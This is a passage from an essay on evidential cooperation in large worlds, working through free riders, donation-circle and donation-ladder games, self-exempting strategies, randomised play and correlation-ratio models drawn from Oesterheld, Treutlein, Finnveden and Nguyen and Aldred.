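In evidential cooperation in large worlds, a cooperator acts in her own region to promote what distant agents value. If she reduces suffering there, every agent anywhere who wants less suffering benefits, and one agent's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Free riders who hold those values therefore benefit too, without taking anything from the cooperators who share them. The cooperator only has to divide her efforts between different sets of values, however many agents hold each set.

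Suppose there are V sets of values and each cooperator splits B evenly among them. Each additional cooperator then contributes B/V to her values, and she should cooperate when

mΔB/V > c.

In a population of ten trillion with ten million extra cooperators, the threshold depends on how varied the agents' values are:

| Sets of values (V) | B must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | c / 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | c / 1,000 |
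| 1 billion (as many as there are correlated agents) | 100c |
| 10 trillion (as many as there are agents) | 1,000,000c |

(These figures leave out one cost, which is that other agents who share her values will also give something up if she does.)

The first row is close to the case where a benefit reaches everyone, and the last row repeats the case where it is divided evenly. Oesterheld's claim that free riders don't matter is therefore much more plausible if distant agents' values fall into a few large groups than if nearly every agent wants something different.

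Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reaches a similar result in a more general model. He sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances, and splits each type into cooperators and non-cooperators. He assumes that the two groups choose independently of each other, though he doubts this is entirely realistic. In a large enough population, the distribution of non-cooperators across types matters but their total share does not, because the model reduces each type's weight in proportion to its share of non-cooperators.

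For example, suppose 90% of agents hold one set of values and 10% hold another. One in a million agents in the first group cooperates, compared with one in a thousand in the second. The first group is nine times as large, but the second contains about 111 times as many cooperators. An agent who wants her help to reach cooperators should therefore give far more weight to the second group's values.

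Treutlein adds that his conclusions may not hold if there are roughly as many types as agents, because the situation then resembles a game with only a few players. He does not settle whether agents' actual values fall into a few clusters.

### Leaving out the free riders

Oesterheld thinks free riders don't matter, but he also recommends excluding them. These positions are compatible because excluding free riders achieves nothing when everyone can receive the full benefit, but leaves more for cooperators when the benefit has to be divided.

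He argues that a cooperator can exclude agents who don't cooperate superrationally without any risk to herself. Every superrational cooperator knows that this rule won't exclude her, and the rule looks the same from each cooperator's position. If she adopts it, that is evidence that the others will too, rather than choosing a limit that shuts her out. The exclusion leaves more for the agents whose cooperation is connected with hers. It isn't a punishment, since a distant free rider will never learn of it and so won't change his behavior.

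In practice there is no sharp line between cooperators and everyone else, because correlation comes in degrees. Oesterheld suggests that an agent gains more by helping those who correlate with her more strongly. He shows this only for two players and says that more complicated cases need further research.

The aiming formula supports this view in a simple case. Suppose a cooperator belongs to a circle of a thousand agents who correlate with one another at a Δ of 0.5, within a group of a billion who correlate at 0.01. If cooperators divide their help among the whole billion, B must exceed about 100c. If the circle's members help only each other, B must exceed only 2c. Oesterheld wonders whether superrational agents would split into clusters for this reason. But the agents who correlate most strongly with the cooperator may also be those whose values are most like hers, in which case they would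 have less to gain from trading with her.

### Choosing recipients nobody can observe

Nobody can check whether an agent in an unreachable region cooperates, so a cooperator has to work out what sort of agent is likely to cooperate and which values those agents are likely to have.

Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent must meet to take part:

1. It cares at least partly about the state of the world, and not only about its own actions or mental states.
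2. It cares about regions where other cooperators might be.
3. Other cooperators can work out what it values.
4. It has some power to help the values of others.
5. It is better off if everyone compromises than if nobody does.

These conditions rule out many possible recipients before anyone observes anything. For example, an agent who cares only about its own comfort fails the first two. It also can't free-ride on distant cooperators, because nothing they do in their own regions can benefit it.

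As a rough start, CLR proposes that people on Earth consider only values that people here hold, and weight each set of values by the number and influence of its supporters who take superrational cooperation seriously. They would then correct for accidents of history, perhaps by using surveys of moral intuitions. This method treats the few people on Earth who are interested in the idea as a sample of the cooperators elsewhere. The sample is small and unusual, and CLR admits that many of the steps rely on intuition, but the method could still direct help better than treating all imaginable values alike.

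Cooperators can gain by spending a large share of their resources on finding out whom to help, even if this improves their targeting only modestly. Suppose every cooperator spends half of her resources this way, and this raises π from 0.0001 to 0.01. She has only B/2 left to give, but her expected gain rises fiftyfold, from ΔB/10,000 to ΔB/200. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden similarly expects agents to spend resources on evidence of whether their correlations are strong enough to make a deal worthwhile, provided the evidence takes few enough resources to get and could change their decision.

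Some evidence would do more harm than good, as the devious postal worker showed. Learning how an agent reasons can help a cooperator choose whom to help without weakening her correlation with it, but learning what it has already decided removes the correlation. She could still have a reason to help an agent she had seen cooperate, because helping such agents is evidence of how agents she hasn't observed will treat her.

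The recipients don't need to see her help either. In ordinary cooperation, people reward the good behaviour they see, so helpers have a reason to advertise their help and sometimes to fake it. Oesterheld mentions governments that play up international agreements from which they gain little. A superrational cooperator gains nothing from being seen, because help she gives in secret is just as good a sign that others are helping. If she spends time on appearances, that is a sign that others are wasting their time in the same way.

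### The donation circle

A recipient may give nothing back because he doesn't cooperate, or because he cooperates but can't help the agent who helped him. These cases are easy to confuse, and they call for opposite treatment. Oesterheld separates the two cases with variations on the donation game.

In the donation circle, six players stand in a ring. A player who sends C gives $5 to the next player, and a player who sends D keeps $2. Nobody can repay the person who helped her, because each player gives to one neighbour and receives from the other.

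If the six players are copies, each gets $5 by cooperating and $2 by defecting. If they aren't, a player should cooperate when 5Δ > 2, where Δ measures her correlation with her predecessor. This requires a Δ above 0.4, or a better than 70% chance that the two make the same choice. Her correlation with her successor doesn't matter. If her successor is a copy of her but her predecessor tosses a coin, she should defect, because her gift to the copy is no evidence about what she will receive.

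People could also cooperate in the circle for ordinary causal reasons if they played repeatedly and saw how their predecessors had behaved. Each player might cooperate as long as her predecessor did. But her cooperation would come back to her only if every other player passed it on. If there are six players and each responds correctly 90% of the time, the probability of this is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With twenty players, it is 14%. The superrational argument doesn't weaken as the circle grows, because it depends on only one pair of players.

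The circle also shows how cooperators could exclude free riders. Suppose a player learns that her successor always sends D. If cooperators help only other cooperators, she can keep her $2, and a predecessor who follows the same rule will still give her $5.

### The donation ladder

Oesterheld's donation ladder replaces the ring with a long list. Each player can still give $5 to the next or keep $2, but the first player has no predecessor, and the last player's cooperation helps nobody. The players don't know their positions. Help only moves down the list, so repeating the game would give nobody a causal reason to cooperate.

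If N players are copies of one another, a player has a predecessor with probability (N − 1)/N. With a hundred players, cooperating is worth $5 × 0.99 = $4.95 and defecting is worth $2. Cooperating is still better with only two players, when it is worth $2.50. All of these players except the last help someone who can never help them, but on average they do better than players who refuse to help.

Free riders remain a problem on the ladder because each gift goes to the next person, even if that person never gives. Suppose the list is long, and copies of the player are scattered at random among free riders who always send D. If half the people are copies, her cooperating is evidence that she will receive about $2.50 more on average, so she should cooperate. If fewer than 40% are copies, she should defect. But if cooperators could skip the free riders and give to the next cooperator on the list,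 nearly every cooperator would receive $5 again.

In a branching version, the donation tree, each cooperator gives $2 to at least three people further down the list, and a defector keeps $5. If each cooperator helps exactly three people, copies who don't know their positions can expect a little under $6 from cooperating. The gain over defecting is much smaller than on the ladder, and they would need a Δ of more than about 5/6 for cooperation to be worthwhile.

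Oesterheld suggests that such hierarchies may be common. A powerful civilisation that comes across a primitive one could take its resources and never suffer for it. But the powerful civilisation doesn't know whether a still stronger one will find it. If strong civilisations reason alike, its decision to spare the weak is evidence that stronger ones will spare it. Knowledge can also be unequal. The inhabitants of a universe with very simple laws might see no reason to believe in any other universe, while those of a more complicated universe might work out that the simple one exists. The second group can help the first but will get nothing in return from it.

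Cooperation becomes much less secure if the players know their positions. The first player on the ladder has nobody above her, so she keeps her $2. The second realises this and defects too, and so on down the ladder until everyone has defected. Updateless players would avoid this by following the policy they would have chosen before they knew their positions. Oesterheld also suggests that someone in forty-second place might do better to assume that the person in forty-first place will decide as she does, without thinking the chain through. This is a fragile basis for cooperation, since it works only while the players avoid an argument that any of them could discover.

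### Exclusions that rebound

A ladder player who resolved to help only people able to repay her would help nobody. Her resolution would be evidence that her predecessor had made the same one, and she would end up with $2 instead of about $5. Oesterheld warns more generally that an agent who looks for rules that favour her over other superrational agents has reason to expect that they are looking for rules that favour themselves over her.

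Once all the help goes to correlated agents, a narrower rule about whom to help can only move it from some of them to others. The average cooperator gains nothing, unless those who remain are easier to help or correlate more strongly. If helping more agents doesn't reduce what each one receives, a narrower rule makes the average cooperator worse off. For example, if each of twenty copies refused to benefit ten of the others, they would get an average of $18 each instead of $38.

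An agent may find it hard to notice that her rule is self-serving. CLR imagines two groups of cooperators. The Straightforwardists, whose priorities most other cooperators share, decide it is enough to do whatever obviously benefits many sets of values. The Complicatedists, who have unusual values, decide everyone must take great care not to neglect values like these. Each group expects other cooperators to adopt the same rule. But each chose its rule because it suited its own position, so its choice is evidence that others will choose rules that suit theirs. CLR calls the mistake of expecting others to adopt such a rule superrationalizing.

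Not every narrow rule has this fault. CLR advises cooperators to concentrate on values they know well, which leaves out most of the values in the universe. If everyone does this, most sets of values still get help from agents who understand them. Agents whose values nobody else has come across would lose out. To reduce this problem, CLR suggests that cooperators sometimes pick an unfamiliar set of values at random and spend time learning how to help it.

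Oesterheld's warning is less convincing when the agents already know who can help whom. Treutlein gives an example with three players, in which players 1 and 2 can do a lot for each other and for player 3, but player 3 can do little for them:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each serves only itself** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Players 1 and 2 cooperate without player 3** | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.33 |
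| **All three reach a compromise** | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 | 4.78 |

The compromise in the last row is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. Players 1 and 2 both do better by leaving out player 3. If player 1 decides to exclude player 3, that is evidence that player 2 will too, which is what player 1 wants.

Someone who didn't know which player she would be should prefer the compromise, since it gives her 4.78 on average instead of 4.33. So the case for including agents who can give little back depends on not knowing one's own position, or on being willing to act as if one still didn't know it. CLR doubts that people could rely on that willingness. A person who favours such a policy because she suspects it will benefit her can't take her choice as evidence of what people who suspect the opposite will choose.

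The excluded player can also end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* describes a game with three players, here called Ann, Ben and Cath. Ann and Ben each have a button that gives the other $3 but costs the person who presses it $1 and Cath $1. Cath's button costs her $1 and gives Ann and Ben $1 each. If only Ann and Ben press their buttons, they gain $2 each and Cath loses $2. If all three press, Ann and Ben gain $3 each and Cath loses $3.

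The players can also send each other money, but Ann and Ben can each give up only $1 before they would have done better without Cath. That would still leave her $1 down, so no deal satisfies all three. Finnveden thinks that Ann and Ben would probably cooperate with each other and ignore her, unless the game was part of a wider setting where treating people fairly mattered. Cath might still press her button, hoping this was evidence that they would send her something and she would lose only $1.50 instead of $2. Finnveden isn't sure that she would have any reason to believe it.

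## Why not defect while similar agents cooperate

A cooperator who doesn't mind helping free riders may still wonder why she shouldn't free-ride herself. If most of the agents who reason as she does will cooperate anyway, she could collect their gifts and keep c as well. Game theorists study when this is rational for a self-interested agent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. But because the agents' choices are correlated, her free riding gives her some evidence that others are trying to do the same.

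### Everyone except Dennis

In Oesterheld's example, Dennis is one of twenty players in the donation game. He thinks that if each player's reasoning determines what is rational for all of them, he would like the conclusion to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". He would then get $43, and the other nineteen would get $36 each.

But Dennis chose this rule because it benefits him, and nobody else has that reason to choose it. Dana, another player, has the same kind of reason to choose "cooperate, unless your name is Dana". If all twenty players exempt themselves this way, they all send D and get $5 each. (Oesterheld refers to a similar discussion by Gary Drescher in 2006.) In practice, Dennis follows his rule just by sending D, because the rest of it is only his wish about what other people will do.

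Hofstadter makes the same point with a story about two concerts on one night. A music lover prefers the first but is curious about the second, so she hopes that Jane, whose taste is exactly like hers, will go to the second and report back. But Jane will prefer the first concert too. If she doesn't, their tastes differ, and her report is worth less. "Choosing D undermines your reasons for doing so," Hofstadter concludes. The analogy is only partly right. Jane's report loses value if her taste turns out to be different, but $2 is worth the same to Dennis whether or not the player it comes from is like him. So Dennis has good reason to want the others to differ from him, but if they are similar, he has no reason to expect them to.

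One of Hofstadter's real players, Scott Buresh, reasoned much as Dennis does. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He calculated that D would then pay about three times as much as C, and sent D. Hofstadter complains that Buresh forgot the others could do this calculation too. But his prediction was good, since six players cooperated. They got $15 each, while Buresh and the other defectors got $43 each.

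### When few others follow Dennis

Whether Dennis is making a mistake depends on how many more players he should expect to defect if he does. If Δ is 0.1 for each of the other nineteen, he should expect 1.9 more defectors, who would cost him $3.80 in lost gifts. He keeps $5 by defecting, so he should defect. Dana may well have the same thought, but she is only slightly more likely to act on it if he does.

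The break-even value of Δ is 5/38, or about 0.13, the same as when the question was simply whether to cooperate. The story of Dennis and Dana therefore illustrates a mistake, relying on a high Δ when hoping for gifts but forgetting it when deciding whether to give, and doesn't add a second argument for cooperating.

Dennis might say that he is confident the others will cooperate whatever he does. If he is right, this limits Δ, because P(C | C) can't be more than 1:

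Δ ≤ 1 − P(C | D).

If he thinks each of the others is 90% likely to cooperate even if he defects, Δ is at most 0.1, and he should defect. But he can't believe this and also think that the others decide as he does, because his own defection would then be strong evidence that they will defect too.

The threshold was higher for Buresh. With Hofstadter's payoffs, a player who expects a third of the others to cooperate if he defects should cooperate only if he expects more than seven-ninths of them to cooperate if he does. Few people would learn that much about their friends from one choice of their own.

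A much weaker correlation is enough to answer Dennis in a very large population, because even a tiny Δ per agent can add up to millions of lost gifts.

### Exemptions based on a real difference

Being named Dennis doesn't change anyone's payoffs, so it is a weaker reason to exempt oneself from cooperating than, for example, receiving an unusual offer. Fourny (2017) points out that Hofstadter's method is specific to symmetric games, where a single rational strategy must put both players in the same position. A player with an unusual offer isn't in the same position as the others, and if she defects only because of that offer, her choice is little evidence of what players without it will do.

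Suppose one player's letter offers her $50 for sending D, while everyone else's still offers $5. She should defect even if the others are otherwise exact copies of her, because she could get at most $38 by cooperating. This reasoning doesn't work for Dana, because her letter offers only $5, which is less than the $38 she could get by cooperating.

The choice is harder if four of the twenty letters offer $20:

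| | Each of the four | Each of the sixteen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone cooperates** | $38 | $38 | $38 |
| **Only the four defect** | $52 | $30 | $34.40 |
| **Everyone defects** | $20 | $5 | $8 |

The four would do best with the policy "cooperate unless you have a special advantage". If one of them adopts it and the other three follow, she gains $20 and loses $6 in gifts from those three, for a net gain of $14. But the sixteen may look for exemptions too. Let d be the drop in each of the sixteen's chance of cooperating if she exempts herself. She then loses another 32d dollars in expectation, so she should cooperate if d is more than about 0.44.

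A narrow exemption therefore benefits a player when it correlates with few agents. It is risky when it really comes from a general habit of looking for exemptions, because everyone has something unusual about them. One check is whether a player would have accepted the exemption before opening her letter. She would have accepted the one for the $50 offer, which raises the average payoff from $38 to $38.60, and rejected the one for the $20 offers. But a player who has already read her letter, and isn't updateless, has no direct reason to care about that average.

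Broad policies have the opposite advantage. Finnveden says that when agents' situations differ, a general resolution, such as to be more inclined to help other value systems, makes it clearer what the others' matching decision would be. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of replies to common objections, likewise suggests a general commitment to benefit the values of everyone who cooperates in this way, because agents face similar choices when they decide whether to commit. In a comment below it, a reader objects that when an agent later has to make a particular sacrifice, its choice may be evidence only about agents facing a similar sacrifice, and no longer about everyone who considered the commitment. If so, agents will be tempted to add an exception each time the commitment requires a sacrifice.

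### Small minorities and powerful agents

An agent with rare values may have a real reason to exempt herself. Suppose cooperators divide their help between sets of values according to how many agents hold each one, and a share w of agents hold hers. Each additional cooperator contributes wB to her values, so (leaving out, as before, what others with her values give up) she should cooperate when

mΔwB > c.

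If B is three times c and her cooperation is evidence that 1,000 more agents cooperate, w has to be more than 1 in 3,000. If it is evidence that ten million more cooperate, w only has to be more than 1 in 30 million.

Even above this threshold, she might prefer a policy that exempts only small minorities. Suppose w is 1 in 1,000, so that cooperating brings her values 3c in expectation. If a tenth of the agents correlated with her belong to groups that small, and only they follow her in claiming the exemption, she loses 0.3c and saves c. If nine-tenths of them do, she loses 2.7c and should not claim it. Dennis is the extreme case, because he is a minority of one and so is every other player, which means they could all claim the same exemption.

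Cooperators can make an agent less inclined to leave. Oesterheld suggests that they should perhaps give extra attention to values they rarely get a chance to promote, since agents who hold those values would otherwise have little incentive to take part. Agents with very common values may also be tempted to defect. If someone who shares an agent's values is already cooperating, her own participation may bring those values no further gain. But if all the agents with those values left the work to one another, none of them would cooperate. Oesterheld thinks that each set of values should probably gain in proportion to the resources its supporters contribute.

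Power creates a similar problem. Oesterheld imagines a compromise that gives equal weight to the wishes of a millionaire and a beggar, so the millionaire spends half her money on the beggar's wishes and gets almost nothing back. Suppose she has $1,000,000, he has $100, and a dollar spent on the other person's wishes is worth $3 to that person. If each spends half on the other, the millionaire ends up with the equivalent of $500,150, so she would do better to refuse. But if each spends $100 on the other, both come out $200 ahead. Her wealth is a reason to reject the equal-weight deal, but it doesn't by itself rule out a smaller one.

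An agent whom nobody else can help has no such deal available. The first player on the donation ladder is in this position, and so is a civilisation that knows it is the strongest. Most powerful agents will be less certain. If a player on the ladder thinks there is a probability t that nobody stands above her, she should give $5 instead of keeping $2 when

5(1 − t)Δ > 2.

If the other agents are her copies, she should cooperate unless she is at least 60% sure that she is at the top. If Δ is 0.5, being 20% sure is enough to make defecting as good as cooperating. Oesterheld suggests that civilisations might have a reason to hide their strength from one another, because the strongest would stop cooperating if it learned that it was the strongest.

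### Becoming someone who does the opposite

Dennis might try to escape the correlation by changing himself. If he could make his choices negatively correlated with those of the others, his defecting would be evidence that they cooperate. A large group can contain only so much negative correlation, but only Dennis would need to be negatively correlated with the rest.

Oesterheld thinks this plan fails for several reasons. To do the opposite of what others do, Dennis would apparently have to find out what they do, which is difficult. He would also have to cooperate when they defect. If he plans to defect whatever happens, his choice isn't correlated with anyone's, positively or negatively. Oesterheld compares the plan to committing to output the hundredth digit of π and then outputting 6 regardless, hoping to make that digit a 6.

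Dennis also gains nothing by turning himself into a committed defector. If his decisions have no connection with the others', he can defect without changing himself. If they do have a connection, his decision to change is evidence that the others are changing too. Suppose twenty copies each turn themselves into committed defectors on Monday. On Tuesday, no copy learns anything new about the rest from its own defection, but all twenty already gave up the benefits of cooperation when they changed on Monday.

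Finnveden argues that an EDT agent choosing a new decision procedure for itself would pick one that tries to benefit the agents it was correlated with when it made the change. The modified agent would not start cooperating in the same direct way with whichever agents its new procedure happens to resemble.

### Holding back

What a player can infer about distant agents depends on what she actually does, not on how helpful she looks, which they can't see. This also counts against the less drastic plan of joining in without trying very hard. Oesterheld warns against a "compartmentalized good will", in which someone talks at length about cooperation but doesn't try to do much for others' goals. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* makes the same point about civilisations that want their AI systems to cooperate with distant agents. A civilisation's superficial attempt is evidence that similar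 civilisations are making superficial attempts too.

Now let a player choose an effort e between 0 and 1. She gives each of the other nineteen 2e dollars and keeps 5(1 − e) for herself. If the others are copies, they put in the same effort, and her payoff is

38e + 5(1 − e) = 5 + 33e.

Half effort brings her $21.50, compared with $38 for full effort. Now suppose the correlation is weaker, so that when she raises her effort, the expected effort of each of the others rises by Δ times as much. Her payoff then changes at a constant rate of 38Δ − 5 as she increases her effort. She should make a full effort if Δ is above 0.13 and no effort if it is below. Half effort is never better than both full effort and no effort.

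This changes if the first hour of help does more good than the tenth. Cooperators may then do best by stopping partway. They aren't cheating one another, because each would want all the others to stop at the same point.

### Leaving it to chance

Dennis could also roll a die, cooperating with some probability p and defecting otherwise. He might hope that the others will cooperate on most of the occasions when he defects. If everyone uses the same p and rolls separately, the expected payoff is 5 + 33p, the same formula as for effort. More generally, when m other players use the same p and the benefits and costs simply add, each player expects

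mbp + c(1 − p) = c + (mb − c)p.

This is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end. If mb is more than c, everyone does best with p = 1. Dennis gains whenever he defects and the others cooperate, but on average he loses at least as much when their dice rolls make them defect.

When payoffs aren't additive, the expected payoff can be a curved function of p, the probability that each player cooperates. In Hofstadter's two-player dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which still rises all the way to p = 1, where each player gets 3. If the temptation payoff were 10 instead of 5, the formula would be 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest at p = 2/3. Each player would then expect about 3.67, more than the 3 from certain cooperation, because a pair with one defector collects 10 in total, while two cooperators collect only 6. In general, certain cooperation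 stops being the best shared policy when T + S, the total for a pair with one defector, is more than 2R, the total for two cooperators. This can't happen in a donation game where b exceeds c.

Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma makes chance essential. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to anyone who replies by telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. They can't communicate or share the prize. If they all reply, nobody wins, and if none of them replies, nobody wins either. So they need a way to act differently while reasoning alike. If each replies with probability p, a given player's chance of winning is

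p(1 − p)¹⁹.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − p = 19p, so the best value of p is 1/20. The chance that someone wins is then about 38%, and each player's own chance is a little under 2%. If each player replied with probability 1/2, the chance that anyone won would be about 1 in 50,000. The payoffs from replying aren't additive, because a second telegram makes the first worthless.

A player who rolls "don't reply" may ask why she shouldn't reply anyway. Hofstadter answers that if she ignores the die when she dislikes the result, she never really decided to follow it. That is a fair description of deciding, but it doesn't give her a reason to obey the die. If she obeys, she certainly gets nothing. If she disobeys and the others obey their rolls, she has a 38% chance of a billion dollars. Even if everyone else who rolled "don't reply" were sure to disobey too, she would be no worse off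 than if she had obeyed. So after the roll, EDT doesn't recommend obeying. To obey, she needs to be updateless or to have bound herself beforehand, perhaps with the button Hofstadter imagines that rolls the die and carries out the result at once.

Oesterheld changes the rules so that exactly five of the twenty must reply, and each of the five wins a billion. If all the players reply with the same probability, the best they can choose is now 1/4, which gives about a 20% chance that anyone wins and a 5% chance for each player. The players can do much better if the letters are numbered on the back. Before turning hers over, each can resolve to reply only if her number is between 1 and 5, a choice obvious enough that the others may well make it too. If they all do, five people are sure to win, and each player has a 25% chance of being one of them. A player who then finds a 12 on her letter would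 gain nothing by breaking the rule, because a sixth reply would cancel the prize.

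## Why copies who share one's aims weaken the case

In most of the games so far, a player cares only about her own payoff, so if she cooperates she loses c once, however many of her copies cooperate too. But cooperation with distant agents only makes sense for someone who cares about what happens in places she will never see. Suppose she wants fewer animals to suffer, wherever they are. Her copy wants the same, and if it spends its money on a stranger's aims, fewer animals get help. By her standards, that is as bad as if she had spent the money herself.

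A vast population therefore multiplies the loss from cooperating as well as the gain. Suppose each of Oesterheld's ten million extra cooperators gives up c to produce help worth 3c, divided evenly among all agents' aims. If one agent in a hundred shares her aims, those aims receive 0.03c from each cooperator. Counting only her own sacrifice, she would compare a gain of 300,000c with a loss of c. But if one in a hundred of the extra cooperators also shares her aims, then 100,000 agents who would have worked for those aims will work for everybody's instead. The loss is about 97,000c, and the gain from the other cooperators is 297,000c. Cooperating is still worthwhile, but the gain is only about three times the loss.

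If half of the extra cooperators shared her aims, the loss would be more than thirty times the gain. Some imbalance of this kind is likely, because the agents whose decisions most resemble hers will tend to share her aims. Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that two agents who decide alike usually do so because of a shared origin, such as similar genes or experiences, which also shapes their values.

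### A million agents

Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, illustrate the trade-off with a model of a million agents. The player is one of 10,000 agents who share the same aims, and the other 990,000 have aims that are neither good nor bad by her standards. An agent can defect by producing $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate by producing $3 worth of value spread evenly over what all million agents want. Her aims get 3 cents from each agent who cooperates. Δ is 0.002 for each agent who shares her aims and 0.001 for each of the others.

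If she defects, her aims receive

- $1 from her;
- 9,999 × 0.002 × $1 = $20.00 from agents with the same aims who defect along with her.

If she cooperates, they receive

- $0.03 from her;
- 9,999 × 0.002 × $0.03 = $0.60 from agents with the same aims who cooperate along with her;
- 990,000 × 0.001 × $0.03 = $29.70 from agents with different aims who do so.

The totals are about $21 for defecting and $30 for cooperating, so she should cooperate. (They leave out whatever the other agents would do regardless of her choice, which is the same in both cases.)

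The difference of $9.33 is a gain of $29.70 minus a loss of $20.37. If the player cooperates, she expects 990 more cooperators among the agents with different aims, and the gain comes from the 3 cents each brings her aims. She also expects about 20 more among the agents who share her aims. Each of these, like the player herself, costs her aims 97 cents, because cooperating takes away a dollar and returns 3 cents. Her own sacrifice is only about a twentieth of the loss, and the rest comes from the others who share her aims.

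### The break-even ratio

The correlation ratio is Δ for agents with different aims divided by Δ for agents who share one's aims. In this model it is 0.001/0.002, or 0.5. If Δ for agents who share her aims stays at 0.002, the loss stays at $20.37. The gain is $29,700 (990,000 × $0.03) times Δ for agents with different aims, so it exceeds the loss only if that Δ is above about 0.00069. The break-even ratio, above which she should cooperate, is therefore 0.00069/0.002, or about 0.34.

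The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let s be the share of agents who hold her aims, B the value each cooperator produces, and c what it could have produced for its own aims. Each cooperator who shares her aims costs them c − sB, and each of the others brings them sB. In a population of N agents, so large that her own sacrifice is negligible, she should cooperate when

(1 − s)N × Δ<sub>different</sub> × sB > sN × Δ<sub>same</sub> × (c − sB).

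Both N and the s in front of it cancel, leaving

Δ<sub>different</sub> / Δ<sub>same</sub> > (c − sB) / [(1 − s)B].

With Nguyen and Aldred's figures, the right-hand side is 0.97/2.97, or 0.33. The slightly higher figure of 0.34 includes the player's own sacrifice.

If only a tiny share of agents hold her aims, the right-hand side is close to c/B, so she should cooperate when B exceeds c divided by the correlation ratio. This is the two-player rule, b > c/Δ, with the ratio in place of Δ. It applies even in a large population, where she can add up many minute correlations, because she must also count what agents with her aims give up. If the ratio is 0.1, a cooperator has to produce about ten times what it gives up, whether there are a billion agents or a trillion.

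The ratio also determines how much weight she should give other people's aims relative to her own. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden guesses that his decisions provide at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his, and infers that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. Nguyen thinks the ratio is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values.

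### Whether only the ratio matters

Nguyen and Aldred say that if a player found all her correlations to be weaker than she had thought, the relative value of cooperating and defecting would not change. What matters, on their account, is the ratio. They add that this requires a sufficiently large population, since in a small one the dollar she takes for herself is a significant part of the total. The condition is important, because a million agents may not be enough. In every row below, 1% of agents share her aims:

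| Agents | Δ, same aims | Δ, different aims | Ratio | Break-even ratio | Defecting | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.34 | $21.00 | $30.33 |
| 1 million | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.49 | $3.00 | $3.06 |
| 1 million | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 1.96 | $1.20 | $0.33 |
| 100 million | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.34 | $21.00 | $30.33 |
| 1 million | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.34 | $21.00 | $15.48 |
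| 100 million | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.33 | $2,001 | $1,545 |

The right choice changes across the first three rows even though the ratio stays the same. Dividing both Δs by 10 leaves cooperating ahead by only 6 cents, and dividing them by 100 makes it much worse than defecting, because her own sacrifice doesn't shrink with the correlations. In the first row, she expects about 20 agents with her aims to change their choice with hers, so her own dollar hardly matters. In the third row, she expects only 0.2 such agents to do so, and her own dollar is most of the cost.

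A larger population solves this problem. With a hundred times as many agents, correlations a hundred times weaker give the original totals of $21 and $30.33. So for any ratio above 0.33, a large enough population makes cooperation worthwhile, however small the individual Δs are.

The last two rows show that a larger population can't make up for a poor ratio. With a ratio of 0.25, cooperating is worse by about $5.50 among a million agents and by $456 among a hundred million. The evidentialist's wager doesn't help at this ratio either, because EDT also recommends defecting, and does so more strongly as the population grows.

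### Small groups and common aims

One of three limits Nguyen and Aldred describe is that their model doesn't let small groups opt out, even though agents with rare aims may do better by defecting. With the model's original figures, any group with fewer than about 1,000 members does better by defecting. Yet in the model, each agent with different aims has a 0.001 higher probability of cooperating if the player does, even if that agent would lose by cooperating. If half of these 990,000 agents belonged to groups that small, and their Δ was therefore zero, cooperating would be worth $15.48 to the player instead of $30.33, and she should defect.

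Another limit concerns very common aims. If more than a third of agents share the player's aims, more than $1 of the $3 she produces by cooperating goes to those aims, so she should cooperate even under CDT and without any correlation. If everyone shares her aims, she is choosing between producing $3 and $1. Nguyen and Aldred think this fits some real situations and not others.

The third limit is that the model fixes the value of cooperating at $3, when agents can probably do more for one another if their aims are more varied. In this model, cooperation is easier to justify when more agents share one's aims. The break-even ratio in a large population is 0.33 if 1% of agents share them, and 0.26 if 10% do. "Superrational Cooperation Among Imperfectly Correlated Agents" notes that in some models where varied aims make cooperation more valuable, having more such agents makes it harder to justify.

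A small change to the model reverses the effect. Suppose there are only two aims, and each cooperator gives up $1 that would have gone to its own aim to produce $3 for the other. The break-even ratio is then s/[3(1 − s)]. It is 1/3 if half the agents share the player's aim and rises to 1 if three-quarters do, because her aim loses money from more agents and gains it from fewer.

The size of the gift and the ratio may also be connected. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that the agents with the most power to help us, such as artificial superintelligences whose values differ from ours, may hardly correlate with us. Close copies of us may correlate strongly with us but have less to offer, partly because they would do much of what we want anyway.

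### Paperclips and staples

If three-quarters of agents hold one aim and a quarter hold the other, the majority has little to gain from an exchange in which everyone gives $3 worth of help. The minority has a lot to gain, so it could offer more. Finnveden works out when two groups can find terms that suit both.

One group, the clippers, cares only about how many paperclips exist in the universe, and the other, the staplers, cares only about staples. Clippers live where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple $1, so a clipper can make six staples by giving up one paperclip. Staplers live where both cost $6, so a stapler gives up one staple for each paperclip it makes. Δ is 0.1 between a clipper and a stapler, and 0.2 between two members of the same group.

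A single clipper and a single stapler can't make a deal. If the clipper gives up one paperclip, it needs the stapler to make more than ten paperclips in return, because the clipper's choice raises the chance of getting them by only 0.1. The clipper would make six staples, but the stapler's choice also raises the chance of getting those by only 0.1. Its expected gain is 0.6 staples, so it won't make even one paperclip in return.

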